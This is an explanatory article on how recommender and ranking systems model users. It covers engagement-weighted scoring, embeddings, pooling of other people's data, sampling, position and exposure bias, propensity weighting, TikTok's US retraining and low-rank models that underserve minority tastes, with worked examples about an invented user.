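# Whose preferences and behaviour recommender and ranking systems represent

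## How a platform builds a model of a user

A recommender system is software that picks items for a particular person, such as posts, films, songs, products or job adverts, from a collection too large to browse, and ranks them. Amazon ran the first widely known large-scale system in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s, as Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

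To rank items for someone, the system needs a *user model*, which is whatever it stores or computes about a person to predict what they will do or like. It builds this model mostly from behaviour, meaning what people clicked, watched, bought or skipped. Most of the behaviour behind any one person's model comes from other people, and behaviour is at best indirect evidence of what anybody wants. The people whose behaviour shapes a feed may therefore not be the people whose wishes it serves.

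Ruth is an invented example of a user. She drives a bus, repairs accordions, and has had an account for two years on an app, also invented, for posts and short videos.

### From request to feed

When Ruth opens the app on her break, her phone sends a request that the platform must answer quickly (within a few hundred milliseconds, in LinkedIn's case). That is too little time to score every post, so a *retrieval* step first uses fast, rough methods to narrow the collection to some hundreds of candidates. These usually come from several sources, such as the accounts Ruth follows and posts similar to ones she has liked. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (Ramanujam, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports that LinkedIn's feed draws on many such sources.

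A *ranking model* then predicts how likely Ruth is to take each of several actions if she sees a given candidate. Recorded actions of this kind (viewing, liking, replying, sharing, buying) are called *engagement*. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that typically scores 512 candidates per request. Two of the actions it predicts are a "long dwell" (staying on a post beyond a set time) and a "contribution" (a like, comment or share).

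The platform next turns the predictions into a single number. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, a sum that also appears in the feed code published by X (2026). For user $u$, item $i$ and actions $a$:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_a w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

Suppose Ruth's candidates include a video on mending accordion bellows and a clip of two football pundits shouting at each other, and suppose the probabilities and weights are these:

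| Candidate | Long view (weight 1) | Like (weight 2) | Comment (weight 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellows repair | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Football row | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.04 |

Ruth is more likely to watch the repair video than the football argument, and more likely to like it. The platform still ranks the argument first because she is more likely to comment on it, and whoever set the weights made one comment count as much as ten long views.

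After sorting the posts, the platform applies its own rules. It may drop posts the user has already seen or thin out a run of posts from one author. The app then shows the list and records what the user does with it, and that record becomes training data. LinkedIn updates its ranking model this way every day.

*Exposure*, meaning whether a user was shown an item at all, limits what the platform can learn about Ruth, because she can't act on a post she never saw. If retrieval missed a good accordion video, the log has no entry for it. Position also affects what she responds to, because people pay more attention to the top of a list. If Ruth responds to the first, third and sixth posts out of ten, her responses partly reflect her taste and partly where the posts were placed.

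Not every company keeps these steps separate. In *GenPage*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced Netflix's chain of specialised models with one model that generates the whole homepage, row by row. In a live test against the existing system, the new model raised Netflix's main engagement measure by 0.24% and cut response time by 20%. It still learns from logs of what people did with the pages they saw.

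### Implicit and explicit feedback

*Explicit feedback* is a rating, survey answer or instruction that someone gives on purpose. *Implicit feedback* is behaviour from which the platform infers a preference. Ruth gives explicit feedback when she taps "show me less of this" and implicit feedback when she watches the pundits for forty seconds, which the platform has to interpret.

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, an early and widely used paper by Hu, Koren and Volinsky, points out that implicit data contain little evidence of what people dislike. If Ruth scrolls past a recipe, she may hate it, she may have cooked it last week, or her break may have ended. Engineers have to choose a convention for interpreting such behaviour. In training, Netflix gives a negative reward to a title that a viewer saw and abandoned, and a larger positive reward to a series that someone watches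 through in one night than to a film that someone leaves after ten minutes. These rewards are reasonable guesses about satisfaction, which Netflix tunes with live experiments.

The line between explicit and implicit signals is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Wang and colleagues count pressing play as an explicit signal, like a thumbs-up, and reserve "implicit" for behaviour such as watching a trailer. Under the definition above, pressing play is implicit, because a person does it to watch something, not to tell Netflix anything. Likes are also hard to classify. Ruth gives them on purpose, but often as a courtesy to whoever made the video.

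Platforms rely on implicit feedback because users produce far more of it than they would by answering survey questions. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging twenty seconds, and skips half of them, leaves records on more than half a million videos.

### The user as a stored vector

A platform's record of its users can be pictured as a table with a row for every user, a column for every video, and a mark wherever a user reacted to a video. Almost all the cells are blank, and the recommender predicts what belongs in them. For a prize competition in 2006, Netflix released 100 million ratings by half a million users. It carried about 18,000 titles at the time, so roughly 99% of the cells were empty.

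Matrix factorisation, the technique that did best in the competition, finds a short list of numbers for each user and each title. Combining a user's list with a title's list roughly reproduces the known ratings and estimates the missing ones. Such a list is called an *embedding*, and it represents a user or an item in such a way that similar users or items have similar numbers.

The usual way to combine two embeddings is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Suppose Ruth's embedding is (0.9, 0.4), where the first number tracks an interest in repairs and the second a weakness for arguments. The bellows video is (0.8, 0.1) and the football row is (0.1, 0.9). Ruth's match with the bellows video is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.76, and her match with the football row is 0.45. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, and nobody labels them. The algorithm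 learns whatever dimensions help it reproduce the data.

Current systems mostly produce these vectors with neural networks. A common design has two of them, called towers, one for users and one for items. *SocRipple* (2025), a method for recommending new videos, trains its towers on past engagement such as likes. For a user $u$ who liked video $i$, with embeddings $e_u$ and $e_i$, write $s(u,i)=e_u^{\top}e_i$ for the dot product. Training pushes up the probability

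$$P(i\mid u)=\frac{\exp s(u,i)}{\exp s(u,i)+\sum_{i'}\exp s(u,i')}$$

where the sum runs over the other videos in the same small batch of training examples. If Ruth liked the bellows video and the batch held only that and the football row, the probability would stand at 0.58, and training would nudge the numbers to raise it. The other videos in the batch play the part of things Ruth did not choose, although she may never have seen them.

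After training, the platform can run the user tower on its own and store the resulting vectors, as *SocRipple* does once a day. Meta does this on a much larger scale. *Mosaic* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of separate models, each specialising in one kind of evidence about a person, such as running counts of likes or the order of recent actions. Ranking models across Meta's products then use their vectors as inputs. Meta computes some of these vectors in bulk for all its users. It reuses others for up to two hours, on the grounds that a user's vector changes slowly.

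### The user as a sequence of actions

A stored vector summarises Ruth before the platform selects a video to compare her with. The other common form of user model keeps her record and processes it when a request arrives. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, which processes a sequence by computing how much each earlier position should count at each point.

For each member, LinkedIn's ranker takes the last 1,000 posts in the training log, oldest first, and puts after each post a code for what the member did with it. LinkedIn discards nine in ten of the posts that got no click, so the 1,000 entries cover a long period. During training, the model predicts each action in the history from what came before it. At request time, LinkedIn adds the candidate posts to the end of the sequence, and the model predicts the member's action on each. A model like this can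 give more weight to Ruth's accordion evenings when the candidate is a bellows video, and to her football mornings when it is the row.

Hertel and colleagues found that the raw history made about 80% of the old model's hand-built inputs unnecessary. At Netflix, each entry in such a history is represented by four tokens (the units a transformer processes): the title, the type of action, how long ago it happened and how long it lasted.

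Platforms combine the two forms. Meta uses sequence models to produce some of its stored vectors. LinkedIn's sequence model also takes in a stored vector that a language model computes from the member's profile. Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, reported that LinkedIn has since begun matching posts from strangers against a language model's summary of each member.

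### Why a personal model comes mostly from other people

Whichever form the user model takes, all users share the same network parameters. LinkedIn, for example, built one ranking model for a service with 1.2 billion members. Ruth's record is an input to a shared model, which makes predictions about her using patterns learned from everyone who has left a similar record, for instance that people who watch reed-tuning videos in the evening tend to skip cookery. Using other people's data to predict one person's behaviour is called *pooling*. Narayanan summarises it as a question that most of the large platforms try to answer: "How did users similar to this user engage with posts similar to this post?"

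Even a very heavy user contributes almost nothing to the part of the model that all users share. Narayanan estimates that TikTok has roughly a quadrillion records, so a user who left half a million over four years would account for about one in every two billion.

Pooling is easiest to see when a person has no record. *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap* (2026) describes a method that sorts established devices into demographic groups, averages the embeddings within each group, and gives each newly activated device its group's average. On her first day, Ruth would be represented by the average for her demographic group. LinkedIn's profile vector does a similar job. For members with fewer than ten past actions, it improved the prediction of long dwells by more than 2%, measured by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a post that got a long dwell above one that did not.

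Other people's behaviour is also useful for members with long histories. A popularity count for each candidate improved the same measure by 2.5%, and Hertel and colleagues kept it because no member's own history contains that information.

In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, about Twitter's 2023 code release, Narayanan argues that the training data matter much more than the code. Two algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different sets of data. If that is right, Ruth's feed depends more on the people whose behaviour was logged than on the choice of algorithm.

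### Three ways to represent someone

Whether the system "represents" Ruth depends on what the word means. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces how in statistics it has meant a typical case, a miniature of the whole and adequate coverage, and in politics it has meant standing for others. For recommender systems, it is useful to distinguish three senses.

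Ruth is *in the data* if the platform trained on her actions. This is a matter of degree, since she may supply ten records or half a million. She is *accurately predicted* if the model's probabilities match how often she acts (for example, she likes about one in twenty of the posts it gives a 5% chance of a like) and the posts she acts on tend to score higher than the ones she ignores. A model can be accurate in this sense even if she ignores most of the posts it recommends. In 2023 people engaged with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. She is *served* if her feed contains what she wants to see.

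Any of these can hold without the other two.

- Ruth has two years of actions in the log, but few other people care about accordions and the model has fitted itself to the many who like football. It gives match highlights a high chance of a long view. She scrolls past them, mildly annoyed. She is in the data, badly predicted and badly served.
- Ruth joined this morning, after the last round of training, and the platform has given her the average vector for her age and town. People in that group watch clips of quarrelling neighbours to the end. So does Ruth, exactly as often as predicted, and she wishes the app would stop showing them. Here she is accurately predicted, without being in the data or being served.
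- Ruth joined this morning, and the model gives notices of road closures almost no chance of a click from her. A business rule puts local notices at the top regardless. She opens every one and is glad of it, since she drives a bus. She is served, by a system that has none of her data and has predicted her wrongly.

Real systems show the same gaps, though less clearly. Inactive users are in the data, but *Trinity* (2026), which presents a recommendation framework for new and inactive users, argues that active users' much longer histories dominate training and leave the model fitted to active users' habits. Zheng and colleagues likewise note that short histories often lead to worse predictions. When LinkedIn introduced its sequence model, time spent rose by 2.38% among daily users and 0.82% among monthly users, with no detectable change among new members. Time spent is a poor measure of accuracy,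 but this pattern is consistent with a better model of histories mainly helping people who have them.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found a gap between predicting Twitter users' behaviour and serving them. Twitter's internal experiments had found that engagement ranking kept people on the site longer than a chronological feed did. Milli and colleagues asked 806 users whether they wanted to see tweets like the ones each feed would have shown them. The ranked tweets scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and the ranked political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The participants were recruited online and judged about twenty tweets each, so the exact sizes of these differences are somewhat uncertain. Still,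 the ranking's results differed noticeably depending on whether they were measured by what people's choices suggest they want (their *revealed preference*) or by what they say they want (their *stated preference*).

A platform can check whether a user is in its data by counting her rows in the log, and it can test its predictions by holding back part of the log and trying to predict it. Neither check shows whether the platform serves her well. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that sincerely tries to make its users better off but observes only their engagement. People in the model sometimes act against their own considered preferences, so some have long sessions that they get very little out of, and the platform mistakes those sessions for success.

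## Whose actions enter the training data

A ranking model learns from a log of actions, so people who take few actions have little influence on it. The log represents a population unevenly because some people don't use the service, users act at very different rates, and each user can react only to what the service showed them. These effects multiply, so a group that is half as likely as another to join, and acts half as often after joining, supplies a quarter as many records per head.

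### Who uses the service

About a third of American adults use TikTok, which is especially popular with younger adults, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Democratic Media Strategists Confront a New Era for TikTok*. That is roughly 90 million people, but TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which took over the app's American operations in January 2026, reports more than 200 million American users. There are too few teenagers to explain the difference. The company may be counting accounts or devices rather than people, and some survey respondents may forget an app they open twice a year. Outsiders therefore can't say with much confidence how many people's actions TikTok logs, let alone whose.

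Research datasets are easier to inspect. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, 2021) examines two old, widely used ones: listening records for about 359,000 users of the music site Last.fm, and a million film ratings by 6,040 MovieLens users. In the Last.fm data, 67% of users are listed as male and 24% as female, and the rest have no gender recorded. Young adults predominate in both datasets.

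Researchers sometimes remove more people when they prepare the data. The MovieLens set includes only users with at least 20 ratings. Neophytou and colleagues also dropped Last.fm users who had listened to 40 or fewer artists, roughly a tenth of the total, because it is hard to make recommendations for someone with almost no history. This is sensible for comparing algorithms, but it leaves no evidence about how the algorithms treat the lightest users.

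### Who acts

In early 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that the most active quarter of American adults on TikTok had posted 98% of the public videos from American adult users. About half of all American adult users had never posted one. On Twitter, according to Pew's 2021 figure, the most active quarter wrote 97% of American adults' tweets.

These figures describe posting, which is probably the most unevenly distributed activity on such apps. People who never post still watch, and watching supplies most of the records on a video app, so the training data as a whole must be less concentrated than posting is in Pew's numbers. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much less, because viewing leaves no public trace. The concentration also differs between predicted actions. The platform behind Ruth's feed could learn about long views from nearly everyone who opened the app, but it relied on the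 minority who comment to learn which posts attract comments. It gave a predicted comment ten times the weight of a predicted long view.

In the Last.fm data, activity differed by age and gender as well as from person to person. Neophytou and colleagues sorted listeners into seven bands by how much they used the service, with roughly equal numbers in each. Of listeners aged 34 and over, 24% were in the lowest band and 9% in the highest. Among those aged 21 and 22, 9% were in the lowest and 18% in the highest. The gap between men and women was smaller, with 16% of men and 11% of women in the highest band.

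Men make up about 74% of the Last.fm users whose gender is known, and they are somewhat more likely than women to be in the top band for listening. Multiplying each group's share of users by its chance of being in that band suggests that men make up about 80% of the heaviest listeners. A model trained on every play would therefore lean further towards men's listening than their share of users would imply.

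No single heavy user has much effect on a model trained on a quadrillion records, but heavy users as a group can supply most of the data. Suppose an app has 10 heavy users who make 100 actions each and 90 light users who make two each. Among the heavy users, 80% of actions favour football, compared with 30% among the light users.

| | People | Actions each | Total actions | Share favouring football | Football actions |
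|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| Light users | 90 | 2 | 180 | 30% | 54 |
| Everyone | 100 | | 1,180 | | 854 |

Of the 1,180 actions, 854 (72%) favour football. Counting each of the 100 people equally instead gives (10 × 80% + 90 × 30%) / 100 = 35%. Because a tenth of the users produced 85% of the log, football looks like the favourite of nearly three quarters of users, although it gets only about a third of the average user's actions.

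In symbols, let $n_u$ be the number of actions by user $u$, $p_u$ the share of them that favour the topic, and $N$ the number of users. Then

$$\text{action average}=\frac{\sum_u n_u p_u}{\sum_u n_u},\qquad \text{person average}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_u p_u$$

The difference between the two equals the covariance of $n_u$ and $p_u$ (a measure of how much they rise and fall together) divided by the mean number of actions. Concentrated activity therefore distorts the average only when heavy users' preferences differ from those of light users. If light users also favoured football 80% of the time, both averages would be 80%, however unequal the activity.

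The right average depends on the use. An engineer predicting the next action in the log should use 72%, because most of the next actions will come from heavy users. Someone who wants to know what a randomly chosen user tends to favour should use 35%.

A personalised model does better than applying 72% to everyone. It takes Ruth's history as an input, and can learn that people with short histories like hers click on football less. But it still tends to favour the heavy users, for two reasons. First, when a person has little history, the model relies on patterns from the pool, and popularity counts are computed directly from the action total. Second, training usually adds up the model's errors over records. In the example, a repeated mistake about one heavy user adds as much to the total error as the same mistake about 50 light users, so training puts more weight on avoiding it. A platform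 can change this by giving each person's actions a different weight.

### What the service showed them

People who use search engines click mostly on a few results at the top of the page, whatever those happen to be. This is *position bias*: an item gets more or fewer actions because of where it appeared. A simple way to model it splits a click into two steps. The person first has to look at the item, which depends on its position, and then has to want it:

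$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{looks at that position})\times P(\text{clicks, having looked})$$

Suppose Ruth looks at the top post 90% of the time and at the sixth post 20% of the time. The top post is about football, and when she looks at it, she clicks 20% of the time. The sixth is the bellows video, and when she looks at it, she clicks 50% of the time. Her logged click rate will be 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% for the football post and 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% for the bellows video, although she likes the bellows video much more.

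*Exposure bias* is broader. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025), in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, use the term for any case where a model's earlier recommendations affect what users do and therefore what the platform logs. One of the two sources they distinguish is *overexposure*, where the platform shows some items more often than others. If half of all viewers like each of two videos, but the platform shows one 900 times and the other 100 times, the first gets 450 likes and the second gets 50. A model that ranks by number of likes will place the first video far above the second and show it even more, which makes the next log more lopsided. Dividing likes by showings would reveal that viewers like the two equally, provided the platform recorded the showings.

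That division doesn't correct for the other source, *competition* from the other items on the screen. Krause and Oosterhuis give an example using the most common choice model, a formula for how a person picks among the items shown. A person choosing between two items takes the better one 88.1% of the time. If a third item is added that falls between them in appeal, the best item's share drops to 66.5%, even though the person likes it as much as before. An item usually shown beside weak alternatives will therefore look more popular than an equally good one usually shown beside strong ones.

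An empty cell in the table of users and videos is therefore poor evidence that Ruth disliked a video. The platform may never have shown it to her, or may have put it too far down the list for her to notice. Platforms can at least separate items they showed from items they didn't if they store what was on each screen. Many research datasets lack that information, but newer ones, such as one from the Norwegian marketplace finn.no, include the alternatives shown to each person.

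Engineers still often treat empty cells as weak dislikes, as in the training method that uses other people's videos as the ones Ruth "did not choose". This can improve predictions, but Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, warn that it also distorts evaluation by favouring models that recommend what is popular. Suppose a new model puts an obscure accordion video at the top of Ruth's list, and the engineers test the model against last month's log. The old system never showed her the video, so the log has no click on it and the recommendation counts as a miss. A model that recommends the football row, which the old system showed to everybody, has a good chance of scoring a hit.

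What a service shows can also change the reactions it records. Some services display a predicted rating beside each item ("we think you'd give this four stars"). In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues review, researchers secretly raised or lowered the displayed prediction, and people's own ratings after trying the item shifted in the same direction. Adomavicius and colleagues call this *preference pollution*. A platform that checks its predictions against those ratings will overestimate its accuracy.

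### Songs people chose and songs they were assigned

People's own choices also make records unrepresentative. They use trailers, reviews and friends to find films and songs they expect to enjoy, so a log would lean towards favourable reactions even if nobody ranked anything. Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance that a value goes unrecorded depends on the value itself. (Surveys have the same problem when the people who ignore them differ from the people who answer.) If listeners mostly rate songs they like, a missing rating is more likely to be a low one, and the average of the recorded ratings is too high.

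Measuring the size of the effect requires ratings that people would not normally give. Researchers collected such ratings through Yahoo's music service in 2006, and Benjamin Marlin and Richard Zemel based a well-known analysis on them. The dataset covers 5,400 listeners who had already rated songs of their own choosing and then each rated ten songs that the researchers had picked at random. The randomly picked songs received far more of the lowest scores and far fewer of the highest than the self-chosen songs did. A model trained only on the self-chosen ratings would predict that people would enjoy music they had been avoiding.

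Marlin and Zemel then tested algorithms that explicitly model why ratings are missing. Adomavicius and colleagues report that these algorithms consistently outperformed those without such a model, both at predicting ratings and at ranking items.

The same people supplied both kinds of rating, so the difference can't be explained by one group being harder to please. But the researchers randomised only the songs. The listeners all used Yahoo's service, had agreed to take part, and had already rated at least ten songs. The study corrects for what each person had chosen to hear, but it can't show what people who rarely rate anything, or who never used the service, would have thought of the same songs.

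### Weighting records by their chance of appearing

A platform can correct for records missing from its log if it knows each record's *propensity*, the probability that the record appears in the log. With *inverse propensity weighting*, a record that had a one-in-ten chance of appearing counts ten times, once for itself and nine times for similar records that are missing.

Suppose the goal is the average of some quantity $x_{ui}$ over all $N$ users and $M$ items. It might be user $u$'s rating of item $i$, or the error a model makes in predicting that rating. The estimate is

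$$\hat{R}=\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{u,i}\frac{O_{ui}\,x_{ui}}{p_{ui}}$$

Here $O_{ui}$ is 1 if the log has a record for that user and item, and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the term disappears, so missing values are never used. The propensity $p_{ui}$ is the probability that $O_{ui}$ equals 1, and dividing by it gives more weight to records that were unlikely to be logged. $NM$ is the number of cells in the full table, including the empty ones. The estimate is right on average because $O_{ui}$ averages $p_{ui}$, so $O_{ui}/p_{ui}$ averages 1 for every cell.

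Take one song and 100 listeners. Twenty are fans, who would give it 5 stars, and 80 would give it 1 star. The true average is (20 × 5 + 80 × 1) / 100 = 1.8. Fans have a 50% chance of bothering to rate it, and the others have a 10% chance. In a typical outcome, the log looks like this:

| | Listeners | Rating | Propensity | Ratings in the log | Weight of each | Listeners represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
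| Fans | 20 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Others | 80 | 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 80 |

The plain average of the 18 recorded ratings is (10 × 5 + 8 × 1) / 18 = 3.2, which makes the song seem fairly well liked. The weighted estimate is (10 × 5 × 2 + 8 × 1 × 10) / 100 = 1.8, which is correct.

The same arithmetic corrects for position. Dividing Ruth's click rates of 18% and 10% by her chances of looking, 0.9 and 0.2, gives 20% and 50%, the rates that describe what she wanted. It can also turn an average over actions into an average over people. Weighting each action on the invented app by one over its author's number of actions lowers the football share from 72% to 35%.

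The example gave the propensities, but a real platform has to estimate them. An analyst who sees only the log knows that 18 of the 100 listeners rated the song. Giving every listener a propensity of 0.18 produces an estimate of 3.2, the same as the plain average. To discover that fans are five times as likely to rate, the analyst needs ratings from people who would not normally rate the song, the kind of ratings the Yahoo researchers had to go out and collect. A platform can learn some propensities by showing a small share of items at random, since it then knows the chance that each item appeared. This makes users' feeds slightly worse, and the platform still has to estimate whether users looked at the items.

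Very small propensities make the estimate unstable even when the platform knows them exactly. Suppose the 80 listeners who dislike the song each have a 1% chance of rating it, so that each of their ratings gets a weight of 100, and suppose ten fans rate it as before. About 45% of the time, none of the 80 leaves a rating and the estimate is 1.0. If one does, it is 2.0, and if two do, it is 3.0. The estimates still average 1.8 over many repetitions, but a platform has only one log. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this variation, which brings back some of the original bias.

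The method can't correct for people whose propensity is zero, because they leave no data to weight. If 30 of the 80 had no chance of hearing the song, the estimate in the original example would settle at 1.5 instead of 1.8, and more data from the same system wouldn't change it. The same problem applies to people without an account, so including them requires data from a different source.

### TikTok's American pool

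TikTok is a rare case in which a government and a company negotiated over whose data should train a feed. A 2024 US law required its Chinese parent, ByteDance, to give up control of the American app or see it banned. In January 2026 a new company with mostly American owners, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over. It announced that it would "retrain, test, and update" the recommendation algorithm on American user data. ByteDance kept 19.9% of the venture and licenses the algorithm to it.

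Little public information exists about what followed. About a week after the announcement, a spokesperson told Campaigns & Elections that retraining had not started. On 6 March the venture's general counsel wrote to the White House that it was "retraining, testing, and updating" the algorithm. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from July, quotes that letter. The opinion's summary describes the algorithm as already revised, but the letter describes work in progress, and the opinion cites no independent check.

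Senator Edward Markey (2026) complained in a letter of 29 May that the venture had published neither a timetable nor a status report. He asked which models it would retrain, and whether it would use people's behaviour or only their profile data. *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026), a court filing by two investors in TikTok's competitors and a former ByteDance employee, alleges that the American and global businesses still share machine-learning models. No court had ruled on the allegation when the motion was filed in March.

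Markey's questions matter because "retrain" can mean different things. Engineers could start from a blank model and use only American records. They could also start from ByteDance's trained model and adjust it with American records. Much of what it had learned from the rest of the world would then remain. According to the court filing, TikTok has about 1.9 billion users, 170 million of them American. If the original model learned equally from every user, Americans supplied about 9% of its data.

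Neither approach would remove the other two filters. Heavy American users would still outweigh light ones, and the American log records reactions to videos that ByteDance's algorithm selected. If that algorithm had rarely shown some subject, the log would contain few reactions to it, and a model retrained on the log would have little basis for showing it more.

Training a model only on users from one country can also make its recommendations worse for some of them. An American who loves Finnish accordion music may have more in common with listeners in Finland than with other Americans, and a model trained only on Americans would lack the listening data that best predicts that person's taste.

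## How a shared model fits common tastes better than rare ones

Even a model trained on data from the whole world works less well for people whose tastes few others share. Sometimes the model has too little data on a person to distinguish their tastes from common ones, and sometimes it has plenty of data but too few dimensions to represent every taste in it. Recording more of a person's behaviour solves the first problem but may not solve the second.

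### How much of a prediction comes from other people

Suppose a platform wants to estimate how often Ruth will finish an accordion video. Her own average is unreliable if she has seen only two. The average over all users is stable, but it has nothing to do with her. A standard compromise, *shrinkage*, mixes them:

$$\text{estimate}=\frac{n}{n+k}\times\text{own average}+\frac{k}{n+k}\times\text{population average}$$

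Here $n$ is the number of relevant actions on Ruth's record, and $k$ is the value of $n$ at which her record counts as much as everyone else's. Suppose $k$ is 10, users in general finish 20% of accordion videos, and Ruth has finished every one she was shown.

| Ruth's recorded actions | Weight on her own average | Weight on other people | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 83% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
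| 100 | 91% | 9% | 0.93 |

Because Ruth has only two actions on record, the estimate mostly reflects other people's behaviour. If she had skipped both videos, it would have been 0.17 instead of 0.33, so nothing she did could have moved it very far.

This is a reasonable way to treat scarce data because, with the best $k$, the mix has a lower average error across all users than either the person's own data or the population average alone. The best $k$ is the variance of single actions around a person's own rate, divided by the variance of those rates between people. If people are similar, $k$ is large and the platform should rely mainly on the population average.

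But shrinkage mainly hurts users who have both unusual tastes and few recorded actions. If a user's true rate is $\theta$, the estimate is off on average by $k/(n+k)$ times the gap between $\theta$ and the population average. For a user with average tastes the gap is zero, so shrinkage does no harm even when there are few recorded actions. If Ruth's true rate is 1.0, her estimate is too low by 0.67 after two actions and by 0.07 after a hundred.

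Large recommenders don't use this formula, but they behave similarly. Engineers usually penalise large embedding values during training, which keeps the embedding of a user with few records close to a default.

### What a short embedding leaves out

In matrix factorisation, the length of the embeddings limits the *rank* of the reconstructed table, which is roughly the number of independent patterns of taste it can hold.

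Take ten users and four videos, with 1 for a like and 0 for no interest:

| | Football 1 | Football 2 | Accordion 1 | Accordion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 8 football fans | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each of 2 accordion fans | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the model has only one number per user and one per video, its best fit gives 1 to the football fans and football videos, and 0 to everyone and everything else. It then reproduces the football fans' rows exactly and predicts that the accordion fans like nothing. This captures 16 of the table's 20 likes, or 80% of the squared signal (the sum of the squared entries). Using the single number for the accordion fans instead would capture only 20%. A compromise between the groups would also do worse than 80%, because it would predict that football fans like accordion videos and accordion fans like football videos.

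In general, the best approximation of a given rank keeps the strongest patterns in the table and drops the rest. A pattern's strength is its *singular value*, which is 4 for the football block (√(8 users × 2 videos)) and 2 for the accordion block. A second number per user would remove the error completely. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so the tastes at risk of being dropped are those too weak to be among the strongest few hundred patterns.

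A pattern's strength depends on how active its users are as well as how many there are. If the two accordion fans each liked ten accordion videos, their block would contain 20 likes, compared with 16 for football. A model with one number per user would then fit the two accordion fans and fail to fit the eight football fans.

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) proves a general version of this result. In its model, a platform keeps only the patterns whose singular values exceed a cutoff $\alpha$, which represents the limits on how much the platform can explore. It then shows each user the item with the highest reconstructed score, breaking ties in favour of the more popular item. The proof assumes that the majority and the minority like entirely different items, and that every pattern in the majority's tastes is above the cutoff and every pattern in the minority's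 is below it. Every majority user then gets a favourite item, and every minority user gets a popular item that they don't want at all. In the example above, any cutoff between 2 and 4 produces this outcome.

The second assumption is hard to meet. Any majority has some weak tastes, and some of these will usually be weaker than the strongest taste of a sizeable minority. On a real platform, the cutoff would probably remove the weak tastes of both groups, so it would not cleanly divide people into those served perfectly and those not served at all. Fedorova and colleagues do extend the result to groups whose tastes overlap.

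They also consider the more realistic case where the platform has seen only part of the table. If none of the likes it has seen come from the minority, the simplest way to fill in the rest is to predict that nobody likes the minority's items. In one of their examples, this happens with as few as 2 of 100 cells missing. Other ways of filling in the table fit the data equally well, so a different algorithm might avoid the problem.

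### Users who act together

Some TikTok users have organised to boost books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses them. Trying to influence other people's feeds may be fairly common. When Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to change what others saw.

The low-rank argument offers one reason this could work. Suppose the two accordion fans like only the first accordion video, and the platform drops patterns with a singular value below 1.6. Their pattern has a singular value of 1.41, so the platform drops it and shows them football. Now suppose four of the eight football fans pretend to like the accordion video, at a strength of 0.9. The singular value of the table's second pattern rises to 1.79, so the platform keeps it. The accordion fans now get the accordion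 video, and the football fans still get football because they rated it higher.

The plan fails if all eight football fans join in. The second pattern falls to 1.18 because liking the accordion video now goes along with liking football, so the platform has less reason to treat the two as separate tastes.

Fedorova and colleagues give a general condition under which such a campaign is guaranteed to work. If $C$ participants each give the target item a rating of $\eta$, they need

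$$\alpha^2<\min\{\sigma^2,\ \eta^2C+g\}-\eta\sqrt{m}\,A$$

Here $\sigma$ is the singular value of the majority's weakest pattern, $g$ is the sum of the squared genuine ratings of the target item, $m$ is the number of majority items, and $A$ is the largest total rating the participants give any one of those items. Extra participants add support through $C$ but also overlap with popular tastes through $A$. The participants must also keep $\eta$ below every majority user's rating of their own favourite, or some majority users will start receiving the target item. Campaigns can succeed without meeting the condition, as the one with four football fans does.

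To test the idea on real data, Fedorova and colleagues trained a small language model on the records of 85,238 readers from the book site Goodreads. For each reader, the model had to pick two of four new young-adult books, two of which the reader had shelved. On a separate set of readers, it got at least one right 98.8% of the time, although random guessing would do so 83% of the time.

The model did much worse with books by ten less popular authors. In 149 cases, it had to choose between one of these target books, which the reader had shelved, and books by very popular authors. It recommended the shelved book in 47 cases, while random guessing would have picked it in about half. The researchers then altered the training data so that 80% of readers of popular books added one of the target books and one earlier book by one of the ten authors. After retraining, the model recommended the shelved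 book in 145 of the 149 cases, and its overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%.

No real campaign is likely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers. The researchers expect smaller groups to succeed too, but they didn't test any because retraining took a lot of computing resources. The experiment also doesn't show that a shortage of dimensions caused the original problem. When a reader's tastes are uncertain, the popular book is a reasonable prediction, however many dimensions the model has.

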